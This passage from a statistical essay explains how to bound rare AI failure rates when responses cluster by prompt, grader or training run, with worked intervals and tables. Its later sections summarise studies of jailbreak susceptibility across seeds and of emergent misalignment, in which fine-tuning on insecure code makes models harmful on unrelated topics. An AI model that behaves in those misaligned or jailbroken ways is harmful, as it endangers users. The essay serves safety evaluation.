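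A borrowed correlation must also be on the right scale. The design effect formula needs the correlation between the pass-or-fail outcomes themselves, but logistic models, a common choice for such data, give a correlation on a hidden continuous scale. For clinical events among British diabetes patients, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that the hidden-scale correlations were much larger than the correlations between the events.

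### Correlations measured in AI tests

Miller's method avoids estimating ρ separately. It starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds the products of deviations from the average score for every ordered pair in the same cluster, divided by n²:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

The method works with unequal clusters, but like the ordinary error bar it collapses to zero when there are no failures.

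Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error gives the design effect, and dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

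| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has the most questions, but its effective sample size is about a third of RACE-H's, partly because DROP averages 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only about three.

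The correlation is even stronger when a program generates many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within rules ranged from 0.872 to 0.914, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of 127 to 133. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the four closest comparisons among the top models was statistically significant when each rule counted as one observation.

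*Who Gets Named* collected 2,400 responses, 20 to each prompt. With a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, the design effect was 5.90, so the responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The study did not apply this correction, which widens error bars, when comparing models. Because every model answered the same prompts, the design was crossed, and comparisons between models called for narrower error bars.

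Clustering can also have a negligible effect. Lee examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. Prompts rarely repeat there, and allowing for correlation within prompts changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% in nearly every comparison. This check would not detect correlation between votes cast by the same person.

These studies measured accuracy, preferences and the naming of people, which are all common enough for ρ to be estimated directly. Their estimates of ρ are a poor guide to its value for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

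### Repeated and multiple graders

Graders make mistakes, so testers often have an AI grader judge the same response several times, or use several graders. These judgments form a cluster because they all depend on the same response. If the grader's errors were independent, averaging ten judgments would remove most of them.

Zhang and Martinez tested this with seven open-weight models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item and under three prompts, for 52,500 judgments. The researchers measured the correlation separately among correct and incorrect answers, so that a model's ability to tell them apart would not count as correlation.

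On VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the grader whose judgments were least correlated under the benchmark's standard prompt, extrapolation suggests that going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to only 1.89, and that no number of judgments would raise it above 1.99. Larger models' judgments were no less correlated than those of smaller models. The graders' own ratings of each item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variance, and usually much less.

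Using different graders helps only a little more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labeled the logical relation between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, any number of similar graders would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

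The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader and roughly 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The effective number of votes was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two further language datasets and on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two responses. Asking the graders to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes slightly, from 2.18 to 1.94.

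Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine graders were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The interval of 2.07 to 2.31 accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of graders. The panel used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer graders may give a different result.

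These figures count independent judgments about one item. Extra judgments reduce only the grading error. If all the graders overlook the same kind of failure, the estimated rate will be too low no matter how many labels the tester collects.

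## Putting an interval on a clustered rare rate

The tester in the opening example saw no failures in 50 responses to each of 200 random prompts. Suppose the tester assumes that ρ is 0.1 and wants a 95% upper bound on the failure rate per response. The bound ranges from 0 to 1.5%, depending on the method. The table compares the methods on this record and on two records with three failures. It lists independence first as a baseline, then the other methods roughly from the fewest assumptions to the most. All the bounds are one-sided.

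| Method | No failures | Three failures on one prompt | One failure on each of three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent responses, for comparison | 0.030% | 0.078% | 0.078% |
| Each prompt scored as failed or not | 1.49% | 2.35% | 3.83% |
| Cluster-robust standard error | 0 | 0.079% | 0.058% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Exact interval on the effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 0.18% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
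| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.086% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model, default priors | about 0.8% | about 1.0% | about 1.2% |

### Scoring each prompt once

The simplest method is to score a prompt as failed if any of its 50 responses failed. The prompts are independent draws, so the exact binomial bound applies with 200 trials. If no prompt fails, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%.

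This bounds the share of prompts that would fail at least once in 50 attempts. A prompt's failure rate can't exceed its chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts, so the same figure also bounds the failure rate per response. The bound needs no assumption about ρ, and it is exact in the worst case, when each prompt either always fails or never does.

With one failure on each of three prompts, the bound rises to 3.83%, although 9,997 of the 10,000 responses passed, because the method counts a prompt that failed once in 50 attempts the same as one that failed every time. Collecting more responses per prompt can raise the bound, since more prompts will eventually fail at least once. The method works best with many prompts and few responses to each. The bound is very loose when most of the testing budget went into repeating prompts.

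### Robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

When every prompt is sampled equally often, Miller's clustered (or cluster-robust) standard error simplifies to √(Σ(f_i − f̄)²)/n, where f_i is the number of failures on prompt i, f̄ is the average number of failures per prompt, and n is the total number of responses.

On a clean record it is zero. With three failures on one prompt, the average is 0.015 failures per prompt, and the standard error is

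√(2.985² + 199 × 0.015²)/10,000 = 0.030%.

Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate of 0.03% gives a bound of 0.079%. With three separate failures, the standard error falls to 0.017% and the bound to 0.058%. This is lower than the exact bound for independent responses, 0.078%, so a method meant to allow for clustering gives a tighter bound than one that ignores it. This happens because the normal approximation assumes symmetric error, which doesn't hold for such a small count.

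The cluster bootstrap draws 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200, keeps all 50 responses to each, recalculates the failure rate and repeats this thousands of times. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of the recalculated rates. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it gives a bound of zero when there are no failures. If one prompt has all three failures, 37% of the resamples miss it and contain no failures, while others include it two or three times. The 95th percentile is three copies of that prompt, which gives a bound of 9 failures in 10,000. If three prompts have one failure each, the bound is 6 in 10,000, which is below the bound for independent responses.

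The collapse to zero is a minor problem in fields where outcomes are common. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, a simulation study of medical trials, found that less than 1% of analyses of cluster averages failed to produce a result, and only when all the clusters within each arm had identical averages. In tests for rare failures, identical averages are often the most likely outcome, because every cluster's average is zero. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure, a test of 200 random prompts has an 82% chance of finding no failures. The interval then collapses to zero and misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% robust interval can contain the true rate at most 18% of the time.

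Both methods also become unreliable with few clusters. With five equal clusters, the robust variance is on average 20% too small, and the multiplier for a two-sided interval should be 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. A bootstrap of five clusters has only 126 distinct resamples. Generalized estimating equations (GEE), a regression method for clustered data, usually rely on robust standard errors and have the same weakness. *Tuberculosis in Prisons* reviews earlier simulations and reports that GEE underestimate the variance with fewer than 40 clusters and are not recommended with fewer than eight.

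When failures are rare, almost all the information about the spread comes from the few prompts that failed, so the number of failing prompts is a better guide to whether the method can be trusted than the total number of prompts. A set of 200 prompts can meet the standards above and still contain too few failing prompts. Robust standard errors suit common failures spread over many prompts. For rare failures, the signs that the interval is unreliable are zero width, a lower limit below zero, or an upper limit below the exact bound for independent responses.

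### An exact interval on the effective sample size

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed an interval for survey data that accounts for clustering and does not collapse to zero width. It modifies the exact binomial interval. They applied it to HIV prevalence and cocaine use in two US health surveys. In their limited simulations, it had better coverage than intervals based on the normal approximation, a logit transformation or a Poisson approximation.

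The Korn-Graubard interval uses the Clopper-Pearson formula with the effective sample size in place of the actual one. With ρ = 0.1 and 50 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.9, so the 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of 1,695. With no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,695, or 0.18%. With three failures, the observed rate of 0.03% corresponds to 0.51 failures in 1,695 trials, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.23%. The bound doesn't depend on which prompts failed, because ρ is assumed and the method otherwise uses only the total number of failures. The full method also includes a correction for few clusters, much like Anglin's, but it is negligible here.

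Survey analysts usually estimate the design effect from the same data rather than assuming a value for ρ. With rare failures, this can remove the correction entirely. If all three failures are on one prompt, the estimated design effect is 2.99 and the bound is 0.14%. If they are on three different prompts, the estimate is 0.985, which makes the effective sample size larger than the actual sample size.

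The US *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) cap the effective sample size at the real sample size. For the record with three separate failures, this returns the bound to 0.078%, the value for independent responses. With no events, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so the standards again use the real sample size. In the example, this gives a bound of 0.03%, which ignores the clustering.

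This is less careless than it sounds, because the standards govern which figures an agency may publish and require an official to review every estimate based on zero events. They require the same review for estimates with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, a measure of how many independent clusters support the variance estimate. But a tester who runs survey software on a record with no failures and reports the bound has no such reviewer. To keep the correction, the tester has to supply ρ from outside the record.

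Even when the sample contains failures, estimating the design effect can make intervals unreliable. The CDC describes the Korn-Graubard interval as generally conservative and good for proportions near 0 or 1. But *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) tested eight kinds of interval in simulations, including this one, and all of them contained the true proportion too rarely when the data were clustered and the design effect came from a simple variance estimate. For intervals that perform well on independent data, the main cause was uncertainty about the effective sample size.

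Coverage improved when Franco and colleagues estimated the design effect from a model with one common ρ across all parts of the survey. The model was unrealistically simple, but it made the estimates much less erratic, which more than made up for any bias. For the same reason, it makes sense to pool data from several prompt sets to estimate ρ, provided the failures are of a similar kind. The simulations don't show how to treat a sample with no failures, because Franco and colleagues excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero.

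### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. The distribution's parameters are a = pd and b = (1 − p)d, where d = (1 − ρ)/ρ. For example, ρ = 0.1 gives d = 9.

The chance that a prompt gives 50 clean responses can be built up one response at a time. The first response fails with probability p. After j clean responses, the prompt looks safer than average, and the next one fails with probability

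pd/(d + j).

With d = 9, the second response therefore fails with probability 9p/10, the third with 9p/11 and the fiftieth with 9p/58, which is about 0.16p. The probabilities for all fifty responses add up to 17.36p. For small p, 50 responses to one prompt thus provide about as much evidence as 17.36 independent responses, and the 200 prompts together are equivalent to about 3,471. Dividing 2.996 by 3,471 gives the bound of 0.086%.

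This is about half the 0.18% bound from the effective sample size, though both methods use the same ρ. The bounds differ because the chance of a clean record depends on how many prompts fail at all, while the variance depends mainly on the prompts that fail many times. If p is 0.1%, the beta-binomial model predicts an average of ten failures spread over about 3.4 prompts, or 2.9 failures per failing prompt. The design effect of 5.9 is also an average number of failures per prompt, but it averages over failures instead of failing prompts, so a prompt with ten failures counts ten times. Dividing the 10,000 responses by 2.9 gives roughly 3,471, and dividing by 5.9 gives 1,695.

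The average taken over failures can never be smaller than the average taken over failing prompts. So if ρ is 0.1, a clean record rules out rates above about 0.18%, however the failures are spread over prompts. But the beta-binomial bound depends on the shape of the beta distribution, in which many prompts have failure rates that are tiny but not zero. If instead 1.5% of prompts fail a tenth of the time and the rest never fail, the correlation is still about 0.1, but the overall rate is 0.15%. Such a model passes the test 5% of the time, and a tester who then quoted the beta-binomial bound of 0.086% would wrongly exclude its true rate.

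More responses per prompt make the problem worse. With 1,000 responses to each of the 200 prompts and no failures, the beta-binomial bound falls to 0.035%. The alternative model, with 1.5% of prompts failing a tenth of the time, still has a 5% chance of showing no failures, because 50 responses per prompt are already enough to detect almost every failing prompt in the sample. The bound falls further only because of the beta distribution's assumed shape near zero, which can't be checked using data with no failures.

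The assumed value of ρ matters even more than the shape:

| Assumed ρ | Bound from the beta-binomial model | Bound from the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.037% | 0.045% |
| 0.1 | 0.086% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 1.49% | 1.49% |

If the tester leaves ρ free, a clean record can't exclude ρ = 1, and the bound goes back to 1.49%.

When failures are rare, the number of failures on a failing prompt depends on ρ but hardly at all on p. With ρ fixed, nearly all the information about p is therefore in the number of failing prompts, and three failures on one prompt count about the same as one. For the three-failure records, the bound is 0.14% when all the failures are on one prompt and 0.22% when they are on three different prompts.

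Three failures on separate prompts are only weak evidence of a low ρ, so they do little to justify lowering the bound. If ρ is 0.1, a prompt that fails at all has a 45% chance of failing exactly once in 50 responses, so three failing prompts will all do so 9% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, all three will do so only 1.1% of the time. Three separate failures are therefore about eight times as likely at 0.1 as at 0.5, which counts against 0.5 but leaves 0.1 quite plausible. Three failures on one prompt barely distinguish the two values, since they are only about 1.5 times as likely at 0.1 as at 0.5.

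### The objection to fractional trials

Kaur rejects putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, arguing that the interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while an effective sample size is usually a fraction and isn't a count of such trials. Kaur's reporting template includes an exact interval on the actual counts and, when clustering matters, a second interval from a beta-binomial model or GEE.

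Franco and colleagues accept fractional counts. The Clopper-Pearson limits can be written as percentiles of a beta distribution, which accepts any positive parameters, and survey statisticians usually insert the effective sample size without rounding. However, the interval's guaranteed coverage depends on binomial probabilities, which are defined only for whole counts, so the guarantee doesn't extend to 0.51 failures. Survey statisticians have also had doubts. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, call a similar adaptation of the Wilson interval "ad hoc". The statisticians behind a 1999 survey of gambling in New Zealand, where the estimated rates were 0.5% and 1.3%, worried in *confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* that Korn and Graubard's simulations had covered a very different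 kind of survey.

Kaur is right that the word "exact" no longer applies, but the proposed replacements also have problems with a clean record, meaning one with no failures. The exact interval on the actual counts gives 0.03% if the tester counts responses and 1.49% if the tester counts prompts. GEE has no finite estimate on its usual logit scale. The beta-binomial model needs the same outside value of ρ as the effective sample size, plus an assumption about the distribution's shape. At any given ρ, the bound from the effective sample size, 0.18% here, is safer for a clean record than the beta-binomial bound because it holds for every shape.

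With a few failures, that argument no longer applies, and the beta-binomial model has the advantage that it can distinguish one failing prompt from three. Kaur's template also lets a tester enter an upper bound on ρ instead of an estimate, which is the only honest option when there were no failures to estimate it from. In practice, a wrong ρ can distort either bound far more than a fractional sample size can. Moving ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies either bound by about four.

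### Hierarchical models and their priors

A tester who doesn't want to fix ρ can give it a prior, a probability distribution over its plausible values. The model that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for clustered data is a beta-binomial with a uniform prior on the overall rate and a Gamma(1,1) prior on d, which is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. To fit the model, a program draws many pairs of values for the rate and d from the priors, weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under those values, and computes the interval from the weighted rates.

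Bowyer and colleagues tested the model on simulated clustered benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Intervals based on the normal approximation missed the true rate too often, even with cluster-robust standard errors. The comparison also included exact and Wilson intervals that ignored the clusters, but only the clustered Bayesian model had the correct coverage across sample sizes.

This success was partly built in, because the simulations drew the true rates and values of d from the same priors that the model used, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. In further simulations with mismatched priors, its coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal-approximation intervals, which is a low standard. These simulations, like those with independent questions, included few rare failure rates. According to the paper, no frequentist methods for such data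 seem to be readily available, but medical statisticians have proposed some. *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* describes two, based on the profile likelihood and the Wilson score, and compares them with several others.

For the clean record of 200 prompts, the default priors give an upper bound of about 0.8%, nearly ten times the beta-binomial bound at ρ = 0.1. The prior on d explains most of the gap. Since ρ = 1/(1 + d), a Gamma(1,1) prior gives ρ a 63% chance of being above 0.5 and about a 1 in 8,100 chance of being below 0.1. A clean record provides little evidence to shift this prior. If the tester fixes ρ at 0.1 and keeps the uniform prior on the rate, the bound is 0.086% again.

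So the default builds in an assumption about clustering. It may be reasonable for reading-comprehension questions that share a passage, and it is cautious for rare failures, but a tester should not present the result as if it came from the data alone. Reporting the bound under two or three priors for ρ would show how much it depends on the prior and how much on the data.

Sampling failure rates from a uniform prior puts few draws below 1%, the range of interest. Of 10,000 draws, only about 100 fall in that range, and about nine fall below 0.086%. A tester can avoid this by drawing mainly low rates and weighting the draws to correct for the oversampling, or by calculating the probabilities on a fine grid.

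### Inferring clusters from the prompts' wording

All these methods require knowing which responses belong together. Responses to a repeated prompt are easy to group, but a benchmark may also contain near-duplicate prompts that nobody labeled. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

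The method groups prompts with similar embeddings and treats the number of groups as unknown. For each possible number, it forms the groups and assumes that all prompts in a group share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. It then weights the possible numbers of groups by how well they explain the results, and averages the groups' rates with equal weight.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool, with two small open models and 25 responses per prompt. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On held-out prompts, the new method's average prediction error was 4% to 73% lower than the simpler methods'. Its results were mostly close to those from hand-labeled groups, which suggests that wording can reveal much of the structure in such benchmarks.

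A safety claim usually has a broader scope than these intervals do. In one test, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and the new one was 24% to 28%. The new interval is narrower because the model averages over the groups in the benchmark and makes no allowance for groups the benchmark left out. In the terms used earlier, it treats the groups as a fixed level. Hand-labeled groups gave a rate of 20%, which is outside the new interval. Weighting groups equally can also change the target rate, just as weighting prompts equally can.

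The uniform prior on each group's rate inflates the estimate when failures are rare. A prompt with 50 clean responses and its own uniform prior has an estimated failure rate of 1/52, or 1.9%. If each of the 200 clean prompts formed its own group, the average would also be 1.9%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.2%. The lower limit of that interval is above 1.49%, the upper bound for the worst case. If all the prompts formed a single group, the upper bound would be 0.03%. The published results show a milder version of this effect. On the attack with the lowest success rate, the observed rate was 4%, but giving each prompt its own group raised the estimate to 7%.

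Similar wording is also an imperfect proxy for whether prompts fail together. Two requests with nearly the same text can differ in the one word that triggers a failure, and a single weakness can affect requests on unrelated topics. Testers can use embeddings to find near-duplicates before a test and then remove them or treat them as one cluster, but embeddings can't determine ρ for a failure that has not yet occurred.

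## Fine-tuning runs and random seeds as observations

A training run is a much larger cluster than a prompt, because it includes every response the model gives. If a fine-tuning recipe produces a faulty model one time in five, a developer who trains five models has a 33% chance of getting no faulty ones, no matter how many prompts each model is tested on.

### What differs between runs and what stays the same

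A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In fine-tuning, it usually sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights the method adds to the model. Hardware is also a source of randomness, because graphics processors can add up long lists of numbers in a different order on each run. The rounding errors then differ between runs, and training can magnify these differences.

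*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each source matters. The researchers started from a public collection of small language models, with 25 recipes for the pretraining data (the general text from which a model first learns) and three pretraining runs per recipe, each with a different seed. They gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording designed to get past a refusal.

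Each prompt's success rate was similar across models that shared a base and differed only in safety-training seed, with an average correlation of 0.984 between two such models. The average was 0.811 for models from two pretraining runs on the same data. Both figures were corrected for the noise from estimating each rate with only 20 responses.

Reusing a pretraining seed does not reproduce the model. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and by the end of training, the weights of the repeats were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a new seed. In a short test of the same set-up, the weights of same-seed runs already differed after the first training step. After safety training, the same-seed models had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the value for separate runs than to the value for a shared base.

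The results were different for the much shorter safety training. Chang and colleagues repeated it for twelve models, keeping the base and seed the same and changing only how the processors divided the work. Each repeat matched its original as closely as either model matched itself, and the overall jailbreak success rate changed by less than one percentage point. A same-seed repeat of a short fine-tuning run is close to a duplicate, so it should not count as a second run.

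Runs of one fine-tuning recipe usually share their base model, training data, test prompts and grader. Adding runs doesn't reduce errors that come from these shared parts. The automatic grader in the jailbreak study counted 52.8% of responses as successful jailbreaks, but a correction based on human labels lowered the figure to 27.8%. The same grader scored all 150 models, so testing another 150 with it would not have revealed the error.

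### The variance of a recipe's failure rate

Suppose a tester trains R models with one recipe, gives all of them the same N prompts and collects M responses to each prompt from each model. If the claim covers new runs and new prompts, the variance of the average failure rate is

V_run/R + V_prompt/N + V_combination/(R × N) + V_response/(R × N × M).

This is the earlier formula for crossed designs, with runs in place of models. V_run measures how much the overall failure rate varies between runs, and V_combination measures how much particular prompts cause failures in some runs but not others. Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the last term, and adding prompts shrinks the last three, but only adding runs can shrink the first.

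Chang and colleagues estimated the size of these contributions for a fixed set of prompts. The jailbreak success rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs on the same data, and 2.1 points between safety-training seeds on the same base model. With 20 responses per prompt, response sampling contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. A single model's rate, used to estimate the average for its data recipe, therefore had a standard error of 3.44 points. Sampling one response per prompt instead of 20 would have raised this only to about 3.5 points.

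Variation between runs can also mislead a developer who compares recipes. When the researchers ranked two data recipes using one model from each, the result disagreed with the ranking based on all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time. These models have only a billion parameters, and the jailbreaks often succeeded, so the 2.7-point and 2.1-point figures are not estimates for a large model that fails once in 10,000 responses.

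A tester can estimate V_run from their own data by calculating the variance between the runs' observed rates and subtracting the part expected from the combination and response terms. If no run shows a failure, the estimate is zero, for the same reason that the clustered standard error is zero when no failures are observed.

### Bounds from a few runs

If the tester observes no failures, they can score each run once, as with prompts, and calculate an exact bound on the share of runs that produce a faulty model. This requires a definition of faulty, such as failing on more than 0.1% of responses, and enough prompts per run to detect such a fault. If a share f of runs are faulty, the chance that all R runs are sound is (1 − f)^R. The table gives one-sided 95% bounds on f.

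| Independent runs | Upper bound if none is faulty | Lower bound if all are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 95.05% |

Five clean runs are compatible with a recipe that produces a faulty model 45% of the time, and ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean runs. If one of five runs is faulty, the upper bound on the rate of faulty models rises from 45% to 66%.

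These figures assume that the test detects every faulty model. If it detects only 80% of them, the tester has to divide the upper bound by 0.8, which gives 56% for five clean runs.

The bound on the share of faulty runs can also give a useful bound on the average failure rate, but only with an assumption about how often a faulty model can fail. Suppose the tester assumes that no model from the recipe fails on more than 5% of responses. If up to 45% of runs fail that often and the rest fail on up to 0.1% of responses, the recipe's average failure rate is at most about 2.3%. Without such an assumption, the upper bound on the average is about 45%.

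### A million responses and two seeds

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by evaluating more than a million responses. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutrally worded sentences three times, and an AI grader scored its 720 completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

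The effect is the average score after training on secure code minus the average score after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein called misalignment consistent if the effect was statistically significant under both seeds. Only two of the 12 open models met this criterion. The table shows the five models with a significant effect under at least one seed.

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
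|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

With only the first seed, the study would have listed Llama-3.1-70B as unaffected, because its effect of 0.99 was not significant, although an effect of 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-Base was. The second Llama seed produced an effect twice as large, which was highly significant. The two Llama results differ by 1.07 points, less than the 1.36 points between the two DeepSeek-V3.1 results, which count as consistent because both are far from zero. A model can therefore be called "inconsistent" when its effect varies no more than usual but lies near the threshold of significance.

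Pooling the five pairs gives a standard deviation of about 0.66 points between seeds. Each effect compares a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, so this figure includes variation from both runs. For a typical effect of 1 or 2 points, one seed gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

If each seed counts as one trial, the table of bounds applies to models with no significant effect under either seed. Two seeds without a significant effect rule out only recipes that show the effect more than 78% of the time, and two seeds with one show only that the effect appears at least 22% of the time. A recipe that shows the effect half the time has a 25% chance of showing it under neither seed and a 25% chance of showing it under both. Sampling more completions would measure the trained models more precisely but would not change these figures.

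All five models had a larger effect under seed 200 than under the other seed. By chance, all five would have the larger effect under the same seed about one time in 16. This may well be a coincidence, but runs that share a seed may not be independent if the seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model.

### How much seeds change the result

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful on average in every combination,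 so the seeds affected the size of the increase more than its direction.

The 0.73 and 0.82 come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, so they include randomness from generating the responses as well as from training. To separate the two, the researchers tested the models at temperature 0, where a model gives essentially the same response every time and differences between scores come from the training seed. They also tested one fine-tuned model five times at 0.7 to measure the randomness in its responses alone. The failure rate at temperature 0 may differ from the one users experience at a higher temperature.

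An unlucky seed can also occasionally produce a much less accurate model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to explain small differences in accuracy, building five more training sets to do so. Then they trained one recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. They estimated the error from the choice of test questions at only ±3.4 points.

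The seeds affected some behaviours more than others. The share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3% in the three runs, but the models reasoned in Greek in all three. A tester therefore has to measure the variation between runs for the specific failure being studied.

A standard interval computed from a few runs can miss a collapse. From the scores of 76.2 and 76.4, the usual 95% prediction interval for a third run is 74.1 to 78.5, which excludes the collapsed run's score of 68.7. Such intervals assume that scores are normally distributed. The exact interval for the share of bad runs doesn't need that assumption, but with one bad run in three, the two-sided 95% interval is 0.8% to 91%.

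Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both numbers depend on a standard deviation of 4.4 points, estimated from only three runs. Even if the runs were normally distributed, the 95% interval for that standard deviation would be 2.3 to 28 points, so the number of seeds needed to detect the largest effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

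Other training recipes are much more stable. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on data with different shares of unsafe images and tested each on 10,000 prompts. They defined their target rate as an average over the randomness of both training and generation, but trained the main conditions with one seed. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. A second seed reproduced the rates for three conditions to within 0.4 points, so variation between runs was probably small compared with this 9.8-point difference. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, all three repeats would agree that closely 5% of the time.

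### Checkpoints and shared bases

Counting responses as runs is the most obvious mistake, but counting checkpoints as runs can cause the same problem. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Successive checkpoints of one run share a seed, an order of examples and all the training up to the earlier copy. The 150 checkpoints in the study by Fraser and colleagues came from 30 training runs, each saved five times. Each recipe had 25 checkpoints but only five runs. If all 25 were clean, treating them as independent runs would give an upper bound of 11% on the share of faulty runs, instead of the correct 45%.

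Checkpoints can show when in training a failure appears. Schreiber and Goldstein searched each affected run for its last checkpoint with no significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who saw only the first run and adopted step 24 as a stopping rule would have stopped the second run 12 steps too late.

Stopping early reportedly avoided misalignment in five of seven runs (71%) while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 29% to 96%, which is probably too narrow because the seven runs came from only five models. A checkpoint with no significant effect may still be unsafe. With fewer completions, fewer effects reach significance, so the same search would tend to approve later checkpoints.

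Whether fine-tunes of one base model count as independent depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants to know how safety training works on any model pretrained with a given data recipe. By Chang and colleagues' estimates, four fine-tunes of one base give a standard error of 2.93 points, while one fine-tune from each of two bases gives 2.43. The correlation between the overall rates of two fine-tunes of one base is about 0.62, the base model's share of the variance within a recipe. Four such fine-tunes are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1.6. These figures are rough because the study had only three bases per recipe.

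If the claim is only about safety training on this base model, the base is a fixed level and its 2.7 points don't count toward the standard error. The four fine-tunes are then four separate observations, with a standard error of about 1.05 points. The same data can therefore support a fairly precise claim about this base model but only a weak claim about new pretraining runs.

### Claims about one released model

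A claim about a single released model doesn't require many training runs. The model's training run is fixed, so V_run drops out of the variance, and 3,000 random prompts with no failures give the usual upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate.

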